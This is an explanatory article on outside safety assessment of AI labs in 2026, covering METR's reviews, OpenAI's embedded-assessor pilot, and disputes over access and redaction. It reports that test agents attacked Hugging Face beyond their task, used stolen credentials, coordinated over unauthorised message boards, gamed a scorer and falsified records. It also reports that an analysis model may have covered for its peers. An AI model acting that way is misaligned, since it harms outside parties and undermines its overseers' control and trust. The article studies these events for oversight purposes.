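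From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR also ran a wider pilot assessment of the agents that AI developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

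### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to attack a program through a specific security flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate. Within days, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

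At the end of July, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

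The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had worked out the hidden data within hours, so they could already submit correct answers. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they got the answers too, so they were trying to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so submitting answers based on the hidden data would have worked.

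Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks on experiments that could give the rest useful information. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out.

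About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were instead trying to fool an automated scorer. That makes their motives less alarming, but a falsified record also misleads human investigators.

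The incident supports the case for examining how AI companies use models internally. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A test tied to a release date would never have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the agents, and METR had published its pre-release evaluation of that model only 12 days before the ExploitGym run began. That evaluation could not show what copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would do alongside hundreds of agents running a different, unreleased model.

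### How the investigators got their evidence

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, each a record of everything an agent had done and thought during its task. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. This made the sample good for studying the attack but poor for studying the group, because it might leave out agents that used the message board without attacking anyone.

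The investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the board to select 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit. For example, until the third visit they thought a term in the messages meant a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent.

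They also checked whether the records were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A company that had left out many of the agents would have had trouble passing this check, unless it had removed their messages too. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained further control of its systems, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered it, though they thought this unlikely.

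Three limits were harder to overcome.

- The investigators could not send questions to the prototype. They could read what it had done, but could not change the circumstances and see whether it would do the same again. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and encrypted it, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data. They had to ask for datasets, and OpenAI decided what to provide.
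- They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that they themselves describe as often unreliable.

The third limit was the size of the records. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, reading a single transcript at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours, and reading all 1,300 would take more than 30 working years. The investigators had six days. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the material.

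GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was covering for them. They found no sign of this, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

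The figures for scale are the most reliable part of the report, because they come largely from counting messages and tracing them to their authors. The account of motives is less certain. The investigators could quote agents that stated their reasons plainly, but AI agents had helped choose which passages they read.

### What OpenAI kept outside the investigation

The agreement listed seven questions, the last added at OpenAI's request. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or what the agents might have done in other circumstances. In a post on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR had recommended that investigations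 of this kind cover all three topics.

OpenAI also limited the period covered to 26 June–13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The company says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

OpenAI's safeguards were also out of scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists as a main takeaway that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking the platform. An outside expert might have asked why nobody noticed, but the public has only OpenAI's own explanation, in a 37-page report published the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. OpenAI says that the investigators' work informed its analysis and that it hired other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and his co-authors did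 not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the authors had to paraphrase others, and it removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used. The authors state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

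Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to these terms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One praised OpenAI for allowing the investigation but called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another praised the quality of the work but argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the investigators again. A third reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

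The second reader's objection is strongest on the choice of questions. The investigators had enough freedom to publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including how many agents were involved and that they had coordinated for days. But a company that sets the dates and approves the questions can keep investigators away from its worst failures without removing anything from the report.

### A risk report with the examples put back

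In METR's October engagement, three of its researchers read an argument that Anthropic had made about its own models and judged, without doing any testing, whether it was convincing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses several ways in which its models might cause a catastrophe. One is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the problems it knows about are unlikely to do much harm, and that severe problems it doesn't know about are very unlikely. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic lists weaknesses in this argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

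Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in one of its classifiers for a different area of risk. A developer can evidently be wrong about its own safeguards for a long time without meaning to mislead anyone.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

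The reviewers based their agreement on the model's limited capability. A model that isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe is safe even if its aims are bad and nobody is monitoring it. But that protection weakens as Anthropic builds more capable models. If the reviewers had relied on good monitoring instead, Anthropic could have kept the protection by maintaining and improving the monitors.

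The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who saw only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

Anthropic may not have intended this, since a company has a good security reason to withhold examples of what its monitors missed. But if a company publishes its successes and withholds its failures, the public version will look better than the full one even when every sentence in it is true. Outsiders who have read both versions can correct that impression without revealing the examples. The public still has to trust those outsiders, but it no longer has to rely on the company's word alone.

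Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, and says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review before publication. An earlier review may have had more effect on Anthropic's own text. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its assessment of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

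For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. A year later, in October 2026, the reviewers had only the internal report. They could say that its argument was weak and its examples worrying, but they could not inspect the monitors or check whether the examples were typical.

### More access and more redactions

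METR was already doing deeper work at Anthropic on another subject, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees for 11 weeks. METR's staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

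According to rud.is, the best tests Anthropic used to measure whether a model could automate research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal further progress. METR looked instead at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that scores on the company's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement very uncertain.

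The access also led METR to question one of Anthropic's conclusions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to serve as an early warning.

Readers can check little of the reasoning behind these judgements. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is hard for an outsider to challenge, but it is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its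 rate of progress would interest every competitor.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. In October, when METR had seen little beyond a single document, Anthropic redacted nothing. Two cases don't establish a rule, but a company has more reason to redact when outsiders have deeper access, because they can learn more of its secrets.

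### Whether METR can act as a check

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some relationships of this kind as conflicts of interest.

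METR does not take payment from developers for this work, but it accepts free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to hire more people. The October review shows that METR's ties to Anthropic did not prevent a harsh judgement. Those ties might still soften other judgements in ways that readers can't see, and the Hugging Face report acknowledges that its authors felt similar pressure.

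Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can tell a company that its monitoring is weak, and it can tell the public if the company allows it, but unlike a bank supervisor, it has no legal power to make the company fix anything. Its influence depends on whether companies, governments and the public take its findings seriously.

Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks the science is not yet developed enough to justify talk of "auditing". Auditors need clear claims and agreed ways to check them, but AI companies rarely make such claims about safety, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that standards don't have to rest on the private judgement of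 a few people.

METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts who might have interpreted it differently can't see it.

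## OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors

METR had to negotiate each of its visits to Anthropic and OpenAI separately, and neither company was obliged to agree to another. In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised a more lasting arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with about as much access as its own staff. OpenAI announced its first version on 16 November, with four organisations. Less than three weeks later, one of them complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its assignment.

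### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made the promise after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public and Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme.

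A company could keep one of these promises and break the other. It could show evaluators everything but let them publish almost nothing, or it could limit what they see and put no restrictions on publication. Both phrases are also vague. Employees can usually read messages in shared channels, find documents nobody told them about and ask colleagues about recent problems. An evaluator with "employee-like access" might be able to do all of this, or might only be able to work in the office on a company laptop.

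Specialists soon said what they thought the promise should involve. On 21 September Charnock and colleagues recommended that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They wanted the assessments to cover, at a minimum, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. A week later Apollo Research argued for "employee-equivalent access" in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo repeated METR's warning that tests just before release come too late, and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example.

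### What OpenAI asked assessors to do

OpenAI published its own plan on 22 September. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, wrote it. The plan lists four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains the two definitions that the rest of the plan depends on. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

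"An agent that tries to copy its own weights will set off an alarm within a minute" would be a safety claim, unlike "Our models are safe", because an assessor could stage an attempt and time the alarm. The definitions partly address Cotra's complaint that AI companies rarely make claims clear enough for anyone to audit.

The first area is the safety cases. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions they had set, and whether training rewards deception or reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The second area is safeguards, for which OpenAI offered grey-box access. Assessors would try jailbreaks and test whether the safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

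The published document was more cautious than the pledges had sounded. A developer would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions. Allowing time for fixes is normal in computer security, but redactions were harder to agree on.

### The dispute over publication

OpenAI had previously required outside assessors to get its written approval before publishing their work, according to contract extracts it published in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI said it was checking for confidential information and factual mistakes. The same rule applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) said in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had reviewed and approved the post.

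On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. The two sides had discussed having employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

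These measures would protect secrets, but they have drawbacks. Staff will probably speak less freely to an evaluator if a colleague sits in. A ban on working for two companies at once is easier to defend, but few organisations can do this work, so it could leave some companies without an experienced evaluator.

A third person told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, competitors would like to know what OpenAI rewards its models for during training, but an assessor who wants to show that training encourages deception may have to describe that reward. If OpenAI removes the description, readers see the assessor's conclusion but not the reason for it.

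Reuters was describing negotiations, not final terms, and the companies' positions were changing quickly. Still, its report shows that both companies endorsed evaluators' freedom to publish in their September pledges before they agreed on what that freedom would cover.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While these talks went on, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni from its safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

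Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, and Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

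Korbak did make that link, saying that OpenAI gave the reason orally, not in writing, and that it was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang gave a different explanation. OpenAI had accused Wang of accessing an executive's email. Wang replied that the company had granted this access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it.

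In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They also denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They urged the company to keep its promise to host outside assessors, and said they worried it might use their dismissal to justify "much more limited access and scope". They addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others.

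Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence and no document supports Korbak's account of what the company said in the meeting. Wang's account suggests that contact with METR was not always the stated reason.

The dismissals could affect embedded assessments regardless of who is right, because the main advantage of working on site is that evaluators can ask staff questions. An employee who has just seen METR's contact lose their job, and doesn't know exactly why, has good reason to say as little as possible. Clear written rules about what staff may tell assessors would help honest employees and make real leaks easier to identify.

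### The four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. OpenAI said the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed.

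OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. That pledge was much stronger, so the programme could satisfy the Accord without fulfilling it.

The table compares the four agreements.

| Assessor | Main question | People, time and payment | Access | Publication |
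|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | For the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, and some staff | Two public reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and did existing checks miss it? | METR's policy is to take no payment for risk assessments | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Under OpenAI's general rules for the pilot |
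| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks from early December, unpaid | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | One public report, without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | A group of interpretability researchers | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

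Apollo has the broadest assignment, covering four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines the behaviour as models undermining the alignment or control of themselves or their successors.

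The fourth claim matters most, because the third depends on it. A search that finds no plans to plot against OpenAI is strong evidence that there were none if a plotting model would almost certainly reveal its plan in its chain of thought, but very little evidence if a model could plot without writing anything down. Apollo therefore has to find out how good the detectors are before it can interpret a search that finds nothing.

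METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within one training run. It can query the run's checkpoints, which gives it a better chance of finding out why something happened than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had, because they could not query checkpoints of the prototype mainly responsible. But OpenAI chose the run, at least for the first phase, and finding no problems in it would not show that other runs had none. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

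Transluce will examine tests that OpenAI has designed and run itself, which is useful because system cards rely heavily on such tests. If a deception test catches only crude lies, a model that deceives people subtly will score well, and an outsider who reads only the score will not know that anything is wrong.

Goodfire's work looks least like outside scrutiny, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety and fix problems in training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it does less to help the public judge them.

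The pilot gives less attention to some parts of the September plan. OpenAI says the first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. This focus is sensible after an attack by agents OpenAI was running internally, but customers may care more about whether someone could use a released model to plan a cyberattack.

### Who decides what assessors see and publish

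Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of an assessor's terms. The table compares them with the general practice and contract extracts that OpenAI published a year earlier.

| | OpenAI's terms in November 2025 | Transluce's terms for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Early checkpoints, some test results and, where needed, models with fewer safeguards | On-site work with selected models, tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
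| Control of the text | OpenAI reviews and approves it in writing | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| The agreement itself | Confidential | Transluce can describe it |
| Unreleased models | Results confidential unless OpenAI permits publication | No published results on internal-only models |
| Payment | OpenAI offers it to all assessors, some of whom decline | None, though OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace |

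The change on confidentiality is an improvement. The older extracts barred an assessor from disclosing the contract's terms without permission. Transluce can now request more access as its work proceeds. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency".

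**Staff.** OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check who will read its unreleased work, but a developer could also use vague concerns about conflicts to keep out a persistent critic. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which are waits before someone takes on work that could conflict with their last job. Companies want these periods because they fear an evaluator will take secrets to a competitor. Long waits would make it harder for an organisation to assess several developers.

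**Conversations.** Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo also cannot publish information based on what employees said unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that the statement is correct. This protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony about its own failures.

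OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an assessor learns on site. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit will be hard to enforce, because most unfavourable evidence from inside a company is also confidential. Transluce and Apollo can both say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

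The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling of Transluce's terms. Under the same restriction, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could have published their findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, but not about the unreleased prototype behind most of the activity. Although OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to keep quiet about unreleased models, embedded assessment is supposed to reveal what happens inside a company before outsiders can use a model.

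**Appeals.** If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also approach the committee directly. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, but the public will have to trust it to act on the results that Transluce cannot publish.

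Transluce will document the conditions of its work using the AEF-1 standard.

### How a finding could reach the public

In a hypothetical example of how these terms would work together, an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that the team switched off a monitor for two weeks during training because it was slowing everything down.

1. If OpenAI has approved the engineer for such conversations, the researcher can ask for details. If it hasn't, and the engineer started the conversation, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before going further. The engineer may well decide to drop the subject.
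2. Apollo cannot publish the story on the engineer's word alone. It can look for a two-week gap in the monitoring records, provided that its access includes that period. If it finds the gap, it no longer needs the engineer's statement.
3. If Apollo can't see the records, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI may confirm the story or decline. If it declines, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.
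4. OpenAI can request redactions before publication. It might reasonably want to hide what the monitor looks for, since that would help someone evade it. It should not remove the gap itself merely because it is embarrassing.

At best, the public learns that a monitor was off for two weeks and what could have gone unnoticed in that time. At worst, it learns only that OpenAI would not confirm something relevant to whether it can detect subversion. Even that little is something a journalist or a member of Congress could ask OpenAI about.

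If Transluce found the same gap while assessing a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could not publish the result. It would report the gap to the Safety and Security Committee, which could demand an explanation from management without telling anyone outside OpenAI.

The difference between the best and worst cases depends mostly on the second step. Assessors who can look up the records themselves don't need OpenAI to confirm anything, so broad access also makes them freer to publish.

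### Whether this is employee-level access

Transluce says its access includes internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had, but is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It calls the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader access, but they have not settled the details.

Apollo also welcomed the pilot, but called it a step "towards" embedded evaluation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training meant to prevent scheming, so it had some reason to expect the relationship to develop.

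Critics focused on how much less access the assessors had than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots.

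An assessor who reads only official documents sees what the company decided to write down, and could miss a Slack message in which an engineer mentions that a test keeps crashing or that nobody has read the alarms since Friday. Slack messages can also contain personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has good reason not to open all of them, but it could let assessors search the channels used by the teams they are assessing.

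OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. Ahmad said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

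This is a reasonable argument for starting small, since a company that has never had outsiders on site can learn from six weeks with a few of them before it opens more of its systems. But it does little to justify falling short of the September pledge, in which Altman promised employee-like access without saying that it would come later. Mowshowitz welcomes a voluntary programme with credible partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

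The pilot's short duration also limits what it can show. In six weeks, Transluce can judge whether a set of tests is good, but not whether OpenAI will keep using those tests properly after the pilot ends. Companies keep training models and changing how they use them, which is a good reason for the continuous assessment that Charnock and colleagues recommended.

### Apollo's complaint in December

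In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the "full scope" of Apollo's assessment. EconoTimes reported the complaint on 4 December, and *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) covered it the next day. Both reports rely on Meinke's post, so they do not independently confirm that OpenAI narrowed the work.

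Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while talks were continuing.

The two statements differ over more than the amount of access, since Meinke refers to the "full scope" of the assessment and Chen to "initial access". Apollo may still be able to do most of what it planned if OpenAI means to begin with one part of one model's training and then move on to other parts. If that part is all Apollo will get, the four-month assessment is now much smaller than planned.

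OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo's expectation of broader access. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI has plenty of discretion over what to select, but the announcement refers to models in the plural.

Access to one part of one model's training would also be poorly suited to assessing Apollo's four claims. Apollo might learn whether that part rewarded subversion, but it could not rule out that the rest of training did, and it would have little evidence on whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. In a memo quoted by Faisal, Nightingale called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Von Arx founded Nightingale, so this criticism comes from the same group that criticised the pilot in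 November, but readers can check the argument against the four claims.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. OpenAI also has a political interest in the pilot's result. Faisal reports that it has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and has pointed to organisations such as Apollo as the alternative. That argument is weaker if Apollo's access is limited.

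Apollo's main leverage was its ability to complain in public. It had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, and within three weeks of the announcement the public knew that Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about those limits. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, the dispute might have stayed private. Publicity puts pressure on OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides what Apollo sees.

### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

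The best evidence of how far Anthropic has kept its own promise is METR's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's access was closer to an employee's than testing through an API allows. But the work began in August, before Amodei made the pledge, so it is better evidence that Anthropic was willing to host outsiders than that the pledge changed anything.

Anthropic's record on publication is mixed. It let METR share its broadest conclusions from that study, which arguably satisfies Amodei's promise about "key findings", but it redacted most of the best evidence. Anthropic also did not give up editorial control over METR's October review of its risk report, because it kept a right to veto the review. It did not use the veto, and the two sides may have agreed on it before September.

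## Designing access that is useful and secure

A clearer agreement might have prevented the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, or at least let outsiders see who was right. In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before work begins.

### Seven questions to settle in advance

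| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's AI agents, controls on what those agents can reach, the alignment of its models, or other areas | At least monitoring, controls and alignment |
| How do they gather information? | From internal systems, staff and documents | From all of these, with the same access as staff who do similar work |
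| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, until the work is finished, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Where continuous work isn't possible yet, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them before starting |
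| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who deals with serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government agency | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

Parity means that evaluators have the same access as comparable staff. If they ask for more, the developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. In OpenAI's pilot, by contrast, the company selects what each assessor sees.

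A rule that gives outside evaluators the same access as a company's own risk assessors is easier to check than one that promises "appropriate" access, because evaluators can compare their permissions with those of a particular employee. But if the company keeps something from its risk assessors, the evaluators won't see it either.

Evaluators need access to systems, staff and documents so they can check each against the others. Documents describe what the company believes about its safeguards, while tests on live systems show whether it is right. Staff can explain what nobody wrote down. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, for example, its researcher found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

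When evaluators have access to staff and documents, employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't read. Companies may also hesitate to share documents because a court can order their disclosure. Charnock and colleagues note that a US federal court made the bank Capital One produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

The recommended minimum covers only AI that the company uses internally. The paper treats this as a starting point and suggests adding protection of model weights and compliance with any future agreement to slow AI development. People outside the company may have other priorities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

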